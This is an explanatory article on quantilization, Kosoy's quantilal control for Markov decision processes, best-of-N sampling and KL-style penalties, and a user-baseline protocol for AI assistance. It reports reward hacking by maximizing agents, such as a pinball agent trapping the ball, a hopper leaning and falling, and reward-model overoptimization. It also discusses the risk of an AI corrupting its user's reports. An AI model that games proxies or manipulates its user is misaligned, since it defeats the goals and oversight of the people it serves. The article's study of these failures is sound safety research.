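# Quantilization and safe baselines in Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic alignment research

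## What is quantilization, and what does a safe baseline guarantee?

Quantilization is a way to limit how hard an artificial agent pursues a goal. The agent starts from a baseline policy, a trusted way of behaving such as what a person would do in its place. It may improve on the baseline, but it may not make any action more than a set number of times as likely as the baseline does. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 for single decisions. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), extended it to sequences of decisions in 2018. In 2021 she used it to sketch an AI that should not leave its user worse off.

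Kosoy's wider learning-theoretic programme aims to prove that an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment will learn to perform well there, with bounds on how well. A policy is a rule that sets the probability that the agent takes each available action in each situation. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is how much less total reward the agent earns than a benchmark policy that already knows the environment. If the benchmark policy would earn 100 points and the agent earns 93, the regret is 7.

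Low regret is useful only if the reward measures the right thing, and often it doesn't. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a proxy utility, a score that matches their wishes in ordinary cases but may not elsewhere. Taylor's example is an agent that tries only to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects real cases. An agent in the boat-racing game Coastrunners circled to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated walkers evolved for speed grew large legs and fell over. A maximizer, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, will find this kind of exploit if one exists.

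### Taylor's rule and its two theorems

Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the rule in *Quantilizers*, a November 2015 paper. MIRI's short announcement, *New paper*, gives the abstract and main results. The paper also appears in AAAI's workshop listing, *AI, Ethics, and Society*, for the 2016 AAAI conference.

A q-quantilizer is defined relative to a baseline policy σ and a fraction q, where 0 < q ≤ 1. It ranks the possible actions by expected proxy utility and keeps them from the top down until they make up a share q of the baseline's probability. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to σ. An action a entirely above the cut-off therefore goes from probability σ(a) to σ(a)/q. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and actions below it get none. With q = 1, the agent imitates the baseline.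 As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the baseline might have taken.

Now suppose that every action has a hidden cost h(a), never negative, which the proxy utility misses. Nobody knows h. All anyone knows is that it averages c when the baseline acts. Writing Q(a) for the quantilizer's probabilities:

Q(a) ≤ σ(a)/q for every action a, and therefore

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ σ(a)h(a) = c/q.

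According to MIRI, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its baseline, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the 0.01-quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

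Taylor's other theorem shows that among the rules that keep expected hidden cost within 1/q times the baseline's, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be, none achieves more expected proxy utility than the q-quantilizer. The entire cost could fall on any single action, so such a rule must give each action a probability of at most σ(a)/q. The quantilizer maximizes expected proxy utility under these limits by giving each action as much probability as allowed, starting with the highest-ranked, until the total reaches 1.

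For example, a baseline might choose uniformly among ten actions with proxy scores from 0 to 9, for an average score of 4.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 keeps only the actions that score 8 and 9 and picks each half the time, for an average score of 8.5. Each of those two actions is now five times as likely as under the baseline. If the top action also causes 2 units of harm that the proxy doesn't measure, the average harm is 0.2 under the baseline and 1 under the quantilizer. This fivefold increase is the most the theorem allows. A maximizer would always choose the top action, so its average harm would be 2.

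Subtracting the worst possible hidden cost, c/q, from the average score gives the performance that each q guarantees:

| q | Average proxy score | Largest rise in any action's probability | Guarantee if c = 0.2 | Guarantee if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the maximizer, here) | 9 | 10 times | 7 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 8.5 | 5 times | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 times | 6.6 | 5 |
| 1 (the baseline) | 4.5 | none | 4.3 | 3.5 |

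So the right q depends on how much the baseline can go wrong. With c = 0.2, the best q is 0.2. With c = 1, no q does better than 0.5, and once c passes 4.5, the agent should imitate the baseline. Using only ten actions also understates the risk of maximizing, since the maximizer can make the action it picks at most ten times likelier than it is under the baseline. With a million equally likely actions, it could multiply the hidden cost by a million.

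Taylor presents the rule as a fix for satisficing, an older rule under which an agent accepts any action that clears some threshold. The standard objection is that a satisficer may clear the threshold in an extreme way, for example by building a second agent that maximizes. A quantilizer can do that too, but the action's probability under the baseline roughly limits how often. If handing the decision to a maximizer is very unlikely under the baseline, the quantilizer will very rarely do it.

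### Why the hidden cost must be one-sided

The proof requires h(a) ≥ 0. If h(a) were negative for some actions, replacing Q(a) with the larger number σ(a)/q could make the sum smaller, and the inequality would fail. A proxy can miss good effects as well as bad ones, so the condition may not hold.

Carey works out how much of the guarantee still holds in that case. He defines performance as the proxy score plus an implicit reward, which can be positive or negative. The baseline is adequate if its implicit reward is at least −c on average. Taylor's setting is the case where the implicit reward is never positive.

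In the ten-action example, the implicit reward could be −1,000 for the action that scores 9 and +1,000 for the action that scores 0. These cancel under the baseline, so the baseline looks adequate. The 0.2-quantilizer takes the bad action half the time and never takes the good one, so its implicit reward averages −500. The same example works with millions in place of thousands, so the quantilizer has no guarantee. Carey proves that when implicit reward is unbounded in both directions, this construction works against any policy that departs from the baseline, so only exact imitation keeps a guarantee.

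Limiting the hidden upside restores a guarantee, but a weaker one. If implicit reward can never exceed b, then b minus the implicit reward is a non-negative cost with a baseline average of at most b + c, and the old proof applies to it. This guarantees the average proxy score minus c/q, minus a further b(1 − q)/q. In the example with c = 0.2, allowing hidden benefits of up to 1 cuts the 0.2-quantilizer's guarantee from 7.5 to 3.5, which is below the 4.3 from plain imitation. A more cautious q = 0.5 would still guarantee 5.6. Once hidden benefits can reach 4.3, no quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation.

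If instead the harm has a limit and the benefit has none, quantilization has no advantage. A maximizer then guarantees its top score minus the limit, and imitation guarantees the baseline's score minus c. Carey shows that no mixture of the two beats the better one. With harm of at most 3 per action, the maximizer in the example guarantees 6, while the 0.2-quantilizer guarantees only 5.5.

The case without limits is probably closer to the real world for an AI that acts freely and at large scale. Ordinary human actions have long chains of consequences, some very good and some very bad, which may roughly cancel on average. A quantilizer can multiply the bad ones by 1/q and lose the good ones that balanced them. Taylor was aware of this, and MIRI lists among the paper's results that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The guarantee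 is better suited to narrow tasks where the agent is unlikely to crowd out some large unnoticed benefit and where doing a moderate factor better than the demonstrator is enough.

Carey also explains why the agent has to randomize. An agent that added the proxy score to a bonus for resembling the demonstrations, then took the single action with the highest total, could choose one that does enormous hidden harm. When there are very many actions, the baseline probability of any single one is close to zero, so even enormous harm from that action might not be noticeable in the baseline's average.

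### The experiments of 2019

For SafeML, a workshop on safe machine learning, Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks. In each task the agent received a proxy in place of the true score. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach the finish on the right-hand hill as fast as possible, and the proxy was how far right the car stood. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay upright and travel forwards, and the proxy was its average forward lean at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the in-game score. The true score subtracted from this a penalty for the time the ball spent between the two upper-right bumpers, where a player can trap it and collect points indefinitely.

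The baseline was human play, recorded in 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate only the top fraction q of these runs, as ranked by the proxy, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01 and five random seeds. Carey compared them with a network that imitated all the runs and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy.

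The maximizing agents gamed the proxy on all three tasks. In Mountain Car, the car stayed up on the right-hand hill without going to the finish. In Hopper, the hopper leaned forwards and fell over, and in Video Pinball, the agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers got better true scores than these agents on every task, but they were substantially better than plain imitation only on Hopper with q = 0.01. Larger values of q brought little improvement there, and on Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms "baselines" on these tasks is therefore too strong.

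The pattern is also the reverse of what the theory would predict. Video Pinball was the only task where the implicit reward had an upper limit (zero, for never using the bumper trick), so it was the only one with a guarantee. Carey points out that a real quantilizer sees only samples from the baseline, and that the network only approximates the distribution it should draw from. These limitations could matter a good deal in pinball, where the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. Hopper had more data and a better proxy. Among the human runs, leaning forwards correlated with good performance, so ranking by lean also picked out better runs.

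### Best-of-N sampling

An agent can approximate quantilization with less computation by drawing N samples from the baseline, scoring each with the proxy, and taking the best, instead of ranking all the actions. An action a can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, which happens with probability at most Nσ(a). So no action becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the baseline, and the expected hidden cost is at most Nc.

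In the ten-action example, best-of-N with five draws scores about 7.8 on average, while the quantilizer scores 8.5 under the same fivefold ceiling. Best-of-N scores lower because it picks the top action only 41% of the time, though the ceiling allows 50%, and sometimes picks mediocre ones.

This is common practice with language models. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and a reward model, a second network that scores answers, picks the winner. The language model is σ, and the reward model's score is the proxy. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed how this fails. They define regret as the gap in true reward between the answer that best-of-N picks and the answers of some good comparison policy. They measure the reward model's error, e, as its root-mean-square size over the language model's ordinary answers. Their upper bound on regret has one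 part that shrinks roughly as 1/N, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. Another part grows as e√N.

The growing part is closely related to Taylor's bound. A likelihood ceiling of N lets an average cost grow up to N-fold. Limiting the average squared error is a stronger assumption, and with it the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality reduces the growth to √N. Huang and colleagues also prove that regret grows at that rate, up to logarithmic factors, for some language models and reward models, so a tighter analysis could not remove the growth in general. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* makes the related claim that true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of such methods.

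Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this fall in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer questions from three benchmarks and raised N to 512. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then dropped to 71.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it dropped from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. By that point, choosing answers by the reward model's scores favoured wrong ones.

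N sets both how much computation the search gets and how far the result may stray from the baseline, so giving the search more computation automatically loosens the restraint. A quantilizer can control the two separately. If the agent draws N samples and then picks at random among the top qN, the ceiling stays at 1/q however large N becomes. Huang and colleagues also separate them, using an algorithm that favours answers according to how far the reward model's score exceeds a threshold, with a separate parameter for the strength of the preference. They prove that the algorithm's performance never drops below a fixed level as N grows, and that its regret is the best possible, up to constant factors, given the reward model's error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes hedging by tuning N or a similar parameter to stop near the peak.

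Yu and colleagues consider the algorithm of Huang and colleagues too conservative, because it holds back from all unusual answers, including good ones. They train a network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and they lower an answer's score when the prediction is poor. At N = 512 this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%, and on BigBench-Hard from 1.7% to 11.0%. The penalty alone, without the reward model's score, reached 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so including the score apparently reduced accuracy there. The penalty works well in these tests, but its proof covers only a simplified linear setting, and it does not itself limit how much likelier an answer may become.

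### Where the baseline comes from

Taylor suggests choosing a σ that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a person and a maximizer. Suppose the goal is to cure cancer, and one way to lower cancer rates is to make another terminal illness more common. A person would almost never do this, so the quantilizer will seldom do it either, however well the action scores. MIRI stresses that the method depends strongly on how the designer specifies σ.

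It is hard to find a baseline that is safe on an ordinary draw and whose top share q contains actions good enough to do the job. If a person would hit on a working cure with probability one in a billion, q also has to be around one in a billion, and the theorem then allows a billionfold increase in hidden cost. For roughly this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which discusses Taylor's idea under the heading of limited optimization, predicts that restricting planning and execution would reduce performance too much for the method to be worthwhile. The size of the loss surely depends on the task. In the ten-action example, quantilizing loses half a point out of nine, because good actions are common in the baseline.

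Human baselines also leave a quantilizer less room to improve on the person as predictions get more accurate. A very accurate model of a person may put 99% of its probability on one action. A 0.2-quantilizer could then raise the combined probability of all other actions from 1% to at most 5%, so it would mostly imitate the person. One could widen the distribution by asking what the person would have done with the options in a different order, in a slightly colder room, or with some random word in mind. This seems mostly harmless, but it can mislead when the changed condition affects which action is best, as room temperature does when deciding whether to wear a jacket. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions would come from. A baseline that is safe for one decision also may not be safe for a long run of them, since Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated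 games.

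## How does quantilization work when actions have later consequences?

Taylor's example of the trouble with repeated decisions has two independent games. In each one the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the baseline picks the number uniformly at random. With q = 1/8, the agent can treat the two numbers as a single action and quantilize over the best eighth of the pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. No pair becomes more than 8 times as likely as under the baseline, and the agent earns about 1.67 on average. If the agent instead quantilizes each game separately, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. This earns 1.875 on average, but every pair in that range is now 64 times as likely as under the baseline. If the hidden cost falls entirely on those pairs, it grows 64-fold, and over ten games the factor would exceed a billion.

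Quantilizing each game separately is fine if the hidden cost is a sum with one part for each game, because each part then grows at most 8-fold, and so does the total. But Taylor warned that assuming such a sum can be dangerous. In her example, a program buys or sells one share every minute, and the baseline does each half the time. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. No single trade is harmful, and quantilization can at most double its probability. Yet together the trades could spell out the source code of a hostile AI, which the baseline would almost never produce.

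Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) keeps the assumption that costs add up over time but drops the assumption that the games are independent, so one decision may change what the agent faces next.

### Hidden cost as a game

Kosoy first restates ordinary quantilization as a zero-sum game. The agent chooses a distribution Q over actions, and an adversary then chooses a nonnegative hidden cost C(a) that averages at most 1 under the baseline σ. The agent's payoff is the average of U(a) − ηC(a) under Q, where U is the proxy utility and η > 0 sets the weight of the hidden cost.

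The adversary does best by putting the whole cost on the action that the agent has made likelier by the largest factor. The agent can therefore guarantee

(average of U under Q) − η × (largest value of Q(a)/σ(a)).

If the largest ratio is 1/q, the second term is η/q. So η plays the same role as the baseline's average hidden cost c in Taylor's theorem, and the best reply to the adversary is a quantilizer with a suitable q. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey credits Kosoy with the point that varying q produces every efficient trade-off between proxy utility and guaranteed hidden cost.

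The game also says something about true utility, U\*, if η is the average amount by which the proxy overestimates it under the baseline:

η = average under σ of max(U − U\*, 0).

Let C be the overestimate divided by η. This C is never negative and averages 1, so it is one of the costs the adversary could have picked. U − ηC then equals the smaller of U and U\*, which is never more than U\*. The true utility the agent will get is therefore at least what it can guarantee against the adversary. A designer who doesn't know η exactly can use any number that is certain to be larger.

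This definition handles hidden benefits more safely than one that subtracts them from harms. In the earlier example, where a hidden benefit cancelled a hidden harm of 1,000, only the harm now counts. It averages 100 over the ten actions, so η is 100 and the agent should imitate the baseline. However, the designer has to know how large the overestimates are, which is harder to learn from overall results than whether the baseline does well on balance.

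### From actions to states

A finite Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of decisions with later consequences. It has finitely many states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is t with probability T(t|s,a), whatever happened before. Each state s gives a reward R(s), which here is the proxy. The initial state is drawn from a distribution ζ₀.

Later rewards usually count for less. Under geometric discounting, the state at step n has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ, where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. With λ = 0.9, the starting state has weight 0.1, the next one 0.09, and so on, and the weights add up to 1. This lets Kosoy describe a whole policy π by the discounted share of time it spends in each state:

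Zπ(s) = Σₙ (1 − λ)λⁿ × Pr(the state at step n is s, under π).

The policy's total proxy reward is then just the average of R under Zπ.

The hidden penalty takes the same form. The adversary attaches a penalty P(s) ≥ 0 to each state, and the average penalty, weighted by the share of time the baseline spends in each state (Zσ), can be at most 1. A quantilal policy maximizes the worst-case average of R − ηP, and the quantilum value is the score it guarantees.

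Kosoy's Proposition 1 removes the adversary from the problem. For any allowed penalty,

Σ Zπ(s)P(s) = Σ [Zπ(s)/Zσ(s)] × Zσ(s)P(s) ≤ largest value of Zπ(s)/Zσ(s),

because the quantities Zσ(s)P(s) add up to at most 1. The adversary can reach this limit by finding the state s where the ratio is largest, setting P(s) = 1/Zσ(s) there, and charging nothing elsewhere. So a quantilal policy maximizes

(average of R under Zπ) − η × (largest value of Zπ(s)/Zσ(s)).

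If π ever visits a state that the baseline never visits, the adversary can attach an unlimited penalty to that state without using any of its budget. The agent then has no guarantee, so a quantilal policy visits only states the baseline can reach.

The policy's departure from the baseline is also limited. The policy must guarantee at least as much as the baseline, whose own ratio is 1, so its largest ratio cannot exceed 1 plus its gain in average reward divided by η. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and η is 0.1, no state's share of time can be more than 11 times its share under the baseline.

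Counting states instead of actions matters because small changes in behaviour compound. Suppose a corridor has ten doors, and the baseline opens each with probability one half and stops at the first one it doesn't open. An agent that always opens them makes each action only twice as likely, but it reaches the end 1,024 times as often. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to give a general lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In their simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

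### A one-step example

In Kosoy's version, the agent can influence states only through its actions, and some distributions over states are unreachable. "Sample from the top fraction" therefore no longer describes what the agent does.

Suppose the agent acts once and only the resulting state counts. Action a leads to state S. Action b leads to G or H with equal chance. G gives a reward of 1, and S and H give nothing. The baseline takes b 10% of the time, so it ends up in S with probability 0.9 and in G and H with probability 0.05 each. Let η = 0.03.

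| Behaviour | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the baseline | 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Always take b | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Always end up in G (impossible) | 1 | 20 | 0.4 |

If the agent could pick states freely, it would, like an ordinary quantilizer, keep the top 5% of the baseline's states, which is G alone. But half of its attempts to reach G end in H, so the best it can do is always take b.

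If the agent takes b with probability p, where p is at least 0.1, it guarantees p × (0.5 − 10η). This rises with p when η is below 0.05 and falls with p when η is above 0.05, in which case the agent should stay with the baseline's 10%. Going below 10% would be worse, since it would give up reward and make S more common than it is under the baseline. So a quantilal policy may have to randomize, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

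The starting state also matters, again unlike in an ordinary MDP. Suppose that half the time the process starts somewhere else, where every action leads to G or H with equal chance. The baseline now spends 27.5% of its time in G instead of 5%. Always taking b at the original decision point raises this to 50%, a ratio of only about 1.8. With η = 0.1, the agent should now always take b because the baseline visits G and H more often, even though the decision itself is unchanged.

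### Computing the policy

Kosoy proves that a quantilal policy never needs its full history to choose actions, only the time and the current state. For any policy that does use its history, averaging its choices over all the histories that lead to each time and state gives a new policy that depends only on those two things, called a Markov policy. It visits every state with the same probability as the original at every step. Since the guarantee depends only on Zπ, the new policy is just as good. Under geometric discounting, a similar average over time also removes the dependence on time, leaving a stationary policy that always treats a given state the same way.

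Kosoy also shows that the quantilum value varies continuously with the rewards, the transition probabilities and η. If the baseline is stationary, the value converges as λ approaches 1 and the agent becomes very patient.

That limit can be bad. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step while it works, and the baseline's carelessness permanently breaks it with probability 0.001 per step. A careful agent could keep it working forever. With λ = 0.9999, the baseline has a working machine for about an eleventh of the discounted time, so the careful policy has a ratio of 11. With η = 0.01, this policy guarantees 0.89. With λ = 0.999999, the ratio is about 1,001 and the guarantee falls to about −9. The agent should now let the machine break as often as the baseline does, because a working machine is rare under the baseline over a long enough horizon, and the adversary may attach a large penalty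 to it.

The first post gave a polynomial-time method for computing the value exactly and a policy approximately. A second post, *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 12 April 2018), gives a way to compute an exact policy by solving a single linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

The unknowns are a number v and, for every state s and action a, the discounted share of time x(s,a) that the agent spends in s taking a. The program maximizes v subject to these constraints:

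- Every x(s,a) is at least 0, and together they add up to 1.
- For every state t, Σₐ x(t,a) = (1 − λ)ζ₀(t) + λ Σₛ,ₐ T(t|s,a) x(s,a).
- If the baseline never visits s, then x(s,a) = 0 for every a.
- For every state s that the baseline does visit, v ≤ Σₜ R(t) Σₐ x(t,a) − [η/Zσ(s)] Σₐ x(s,a).

The second constraint ensures that the shares are possible, since time spent in a state has to come from starting there or arriving there. The last constraint is one inequality for each state the adversary might single out, so v can't exceed the guarantee against the worst of them. The largest v that meets the constraints is the quantilum value. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/Σ_b x(s,b), and may do anything in states it never visits.

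For a given number of states, this makes quantilization about as tractable as ordinary planning, but that number can be very large. In the trading example, if the state records only the latest trade, the penalty can't depend on the sequence, and the guarantee doesn't cover the hostile program. If the state records the whole file, the guarantee does cover it, but there are more than 2 to the power of a million states. The method also needs exact transition probabilities, and Kosoy left unknown environments to later work. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build, which seems fair for this version too.

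### Why the largest ratio and not an average?

Developers of language models also keep a trained model close to a baseline, but they usually measure distance differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model's reward is its score from a reward model fitted to people's judgements, minus a penalty proportional to its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. KL divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so a huge ratio on a rare outcome barely affects it.

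Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can go badly wrong when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any such baseline distribution with a finite average, some other distribution has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the baseline as close to zero as one likes. The proof raises the chance of a reward above t to c/t, for a fixed c, and lets t grow. The average reward rises by at least about c, while the KL divergence approaches zero.

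For example, suppose the baseline has a 1/t² chance of a reward above t, and c = 100. The table also gives the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which is 1 less than the average ratio under the new policy.

| t | Chance of exceeding t, before and after | Rise in average reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² → 10⁻⁴ | about 200 | 0.0017 | about 10,000 | 10⁸ |
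| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ → 10⁻⁷ | about 200 | 0.0000024 | about 10,000 | 10¹¹ |

If the extreme rewards are all errors by the reward model, the rise of 200 is worthless, yet the KL penalty for it is very small. Kosoy's penalty would be η times a hundred million in the first row and a thousand times larger in the second. If the ratio were capped at 10, the average reward could not exceed 20, which is 10 times the baseline's average, whatever the shape of the tail.

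The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely produce other policies. They also prove that if the error and the true utility are independent and both have light tails, and true utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit. The scores of two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms) and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are only modestly reassuring, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and real errors are probably not independent of quality.

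The χ² divergence lies between the two measures. Laidlaw and colleagues apply it to shares of time, as Kosoy does with the ratio, though they count state–action pairs. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above 0 under the baseline. Measuring each gain over the baseline in that reward's standard deviations there, they prove

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

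With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² divergence of 4, the true gain is at least 1. The penalty grows with the square root of χ², much as best-of-N's regret grows with √N, because both results limit the average squared error.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In the insulin simulation, the baseline's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and maximizing the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599. Penalties on action probabilities kept it close to the baseline, at −74.8 with χ² and −73.4 with KL. Penalties on shares of time raised it to −47.6 with χ² and −48.9 with KL, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. In that task, penalizing shares of time instead of action probabilities mattered far more than the choice of divergence. In language-model training, where the two kinds of penalty coincide, χ² did slightly better than KL, 16.94 against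 16.81. The results for each penalty use the strength that gave the highest true reward, but a designer would not normally have the true reward to choose by.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied the Rényi divergences, the family to which these measures belong. The order of a divergence sets how much weight large ratios get. KL is the limit at order 1, order 2 is a function of χ², and the logarithm of Kosoy's largest ratio is the limit at infinity. Zhang and colleagues prove that penalties of order above 1 keep the reward finite for many heavy-tailed distributions where a KL penalty does not. Their proof covers tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, which excludes power laws like the one in the table. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy closer to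 the true reward than KL did.

A higher order requires weaker assumptions about the hidden cost. A limit on χ² controls the cost only if the square of the cost has a finite average under the baseline, while a limit on the largest ratio requires only that the cost itself have a finite average. However, the largest ratio is also the hardest to measure. A developer can compute how much more likely a language model has become to give any particular answer, but finding the answer with the largest increase requires searching all of them, and a sample will usually miss it.

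## How could an AI use its user's own behaviour as the baseline?

Quantilization's guarantees depend on knowing how much hidden harm the baseline does on average. In a comment posted on 17 March 2021, Kosoy proposed getting both the baseline and a limit on its harm from the AI's user. The baseline is whatever the user would do without help, and the user regularly forecasts how likely that is to go wrong. The AI takes over for short periods, chooses among things the user might have done, and then goes back to behaving as the user would.

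### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy's Hippocratic principle requires that an AI not make things worse in expectation, judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone.

The AI doesn't know exactly how the world works, how the user behaves or what the user values, so it starts with a probability distribution ζ over possible universes. Each universe υ has its own environment, its own policy for the user, and its own function V, which gives the value of any state as the user sees it. Write A(υ,T) for the expected value of V at time T if the user acts alone in universe υ, and B(υ,T) for the same quantity if the AI's policy is in force. The principle then requires, for every T,

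average over υ drawn from ζ of max(0, A(υ,T) − B(υ,T)) ≤ δ.

T is an event that marks when to measure the outcome, such as the end of a project. It must be certain to happen eventually under any policy. Because the inequality must hold for every such T, the AI can't leave the user worse off now and plan to make up for it later. It can still spend money today if the user considers the resulting position at least as good. The tolerance δ is small but not zero, because an AI that is still learning can't avoid every loss.

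Taking the maximum with 0 stops gains in one universe from offsetting losses in another. Suppose the AI considers two universes equally likely, and a plan would gain 0.5 in one and lose 0.1 in the other. The plan gains 0.2 on average, but its average shortfall is 0.05, so a δ of 0.01 rules it out. Good and bad luck within a single universe still cancel out, because A and B are averages.

Kosoy argues for the principle by considering people who already have a Hippocratic AI and can either run it or keep thinking about other designs. Thinking about other designs is one of the things they might do without the AI, so the principle implies that running it is, in their own eyes, at least as good as waiting for a better design.

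This is a good argument for users who trust their own judgement, but it also depends on ζ. If ζ gives the real universe a probability of only 1%, a δ of 0.001 allows a shortfall of up to 0.1 in that universe. A user with false beliefs could actually end up worse off, even if the AI kept to the principle.

### Steering by short manoeuvres

Kosoy gives Hippocratic timeline-driven learning as an example of a protocol that meets the standard. The AI and the user share one set of controls, which Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pictures as a computer keyboard in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* (2021). At each step the AI either acts or delegates the step to the user. Kosoy assumes for simplicity that the task, such as building a defence against malign AI, either succeeds or fails.

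The user keeps reporting a timeline, which gives the chances that the task will have succeeded or failed by any given time if the user carries on alone. In Byrnes's example, the user might report a 0.01% chance of succeeding within the hour, a 0.01% chance of failing, and a 99.98% chance of still being at work. The AI learns by watching to predict what the user would do and what they would report afterwards.

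Reports can be false, because something may manipulate the user or hack the input channel. Kosoy counts any such corruption as task failure, so if the user correctly forecasts a 0.1% chance of failure within the hour, the corruption probability ε for that hour is at most 0.1%.

The AI can now attempt a short manoeuvre:

1. It considers the courses of action that the user might take over the next hour, and how likely each one is.
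2. It ranks them by the chance of eventual success that it expects the user to report at the end of the hour.
3. It picks one at random from the top fraction q, as a quantilizer does, and carries it out.
4. It returns to the user's policy, and the user reports a new timeline.

If the new timeline also shows little risk of failing soon, the AI can do this again. Kosoy describes the result as "gradually bending the user's trajectory towards success".

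Kosoy defines the AI as an agent that maximizes its estimate of the user's utility, subject to the Hippocratic principle, not as one that follows this procedure. Always delegating would satisfy the principle but wouldn't improve on the user. The manoeuvres are meant to prove that an AI can do better without violating it. An AI that knew more, or that could assume the user was roughly rational, might find a better method.

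### When must a manoeuvre help?

The limit on corruption is Taylor's theorem with corruption as the hidden cost. Each course of action for the hour counts as a single action. The chance of corruption averages ε under the user's policy σ, so under the quantilizer's probabilities Q,

chance of corruption ≤ ε/q.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, asked Kosoy whether the idea was to keep at least twice as many actions as might be corrupted. She agreed, but said the multiple should be much higher. With q = 2ε, the AI could still corrupt the user half the time.

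Kosoy does not spell out when a manoeuvre must improve the user's prospects, but her assumptions suggest a condition. What follows is a reconstruction. Suppose that an uncorrupted user's report is accurate and that corruption reduces the true chance of success to zero. Let r be the chance of success that the user reports at the end of the hour. A corrupted report can overstate the truth by at most 1, so

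true chance of success after the manoeuvre ≥ (average of r under Q) − ε/q.

If the user had acted alone, the true chance would have been at most the average of r under σ. So the manoeuvre must help if the average report in the top fraction q exceeds the baseline's average by more than ε/q.

For example, suppose the user would report a 20% chance of success on average after an hour of working alone, and ε is 0.1%. The table shows how the guarantee might change as the AI becomes more selective:

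| q | Average reported success | Most that corruption can cost | Guaranteed true chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 0.5 points | 25.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 2 points | 28% |
| 1% | 33% | 10 points | 23% |
| 0.1% | 35% | 100 points | none |

With q = 5%, the reported chance rises from 20% to 30%, and corruption can reduce that 10-point gain by at most 2 points. A smaller q raises the reported chance further but weakens the guarantee. Since the AI can estimate every number in the table, it can choose q itself, or delegate if no value of q helps.

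Byrnes explains the idea with best-of-N sampling. The AI draws five courses of action from its model of the user and takes the one it expects to leave her most optimistic. In his first version, a comment from August 2021, the user gives herself a 99% chance of eventually succeeding. Eating a cannabis brownie would make her more optimistic but less likely to succeed. If her forecast is right, she would eat it at most 1% of the time. The AI would therefore choose it at most 5% of the time, and otherwise it would probably do something better than she would have.

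Kosoy called this "about right", but pointed out that people typically want an AI's help with tasks they would probably fail at alone. Suppose the user expects to fail 80% of the time. For the task as a whole, the user's forecast shows only that ε is at most 80%. If q is 80% or less, the bound ε/q could then be 100% or more, which would guarantee nothing.

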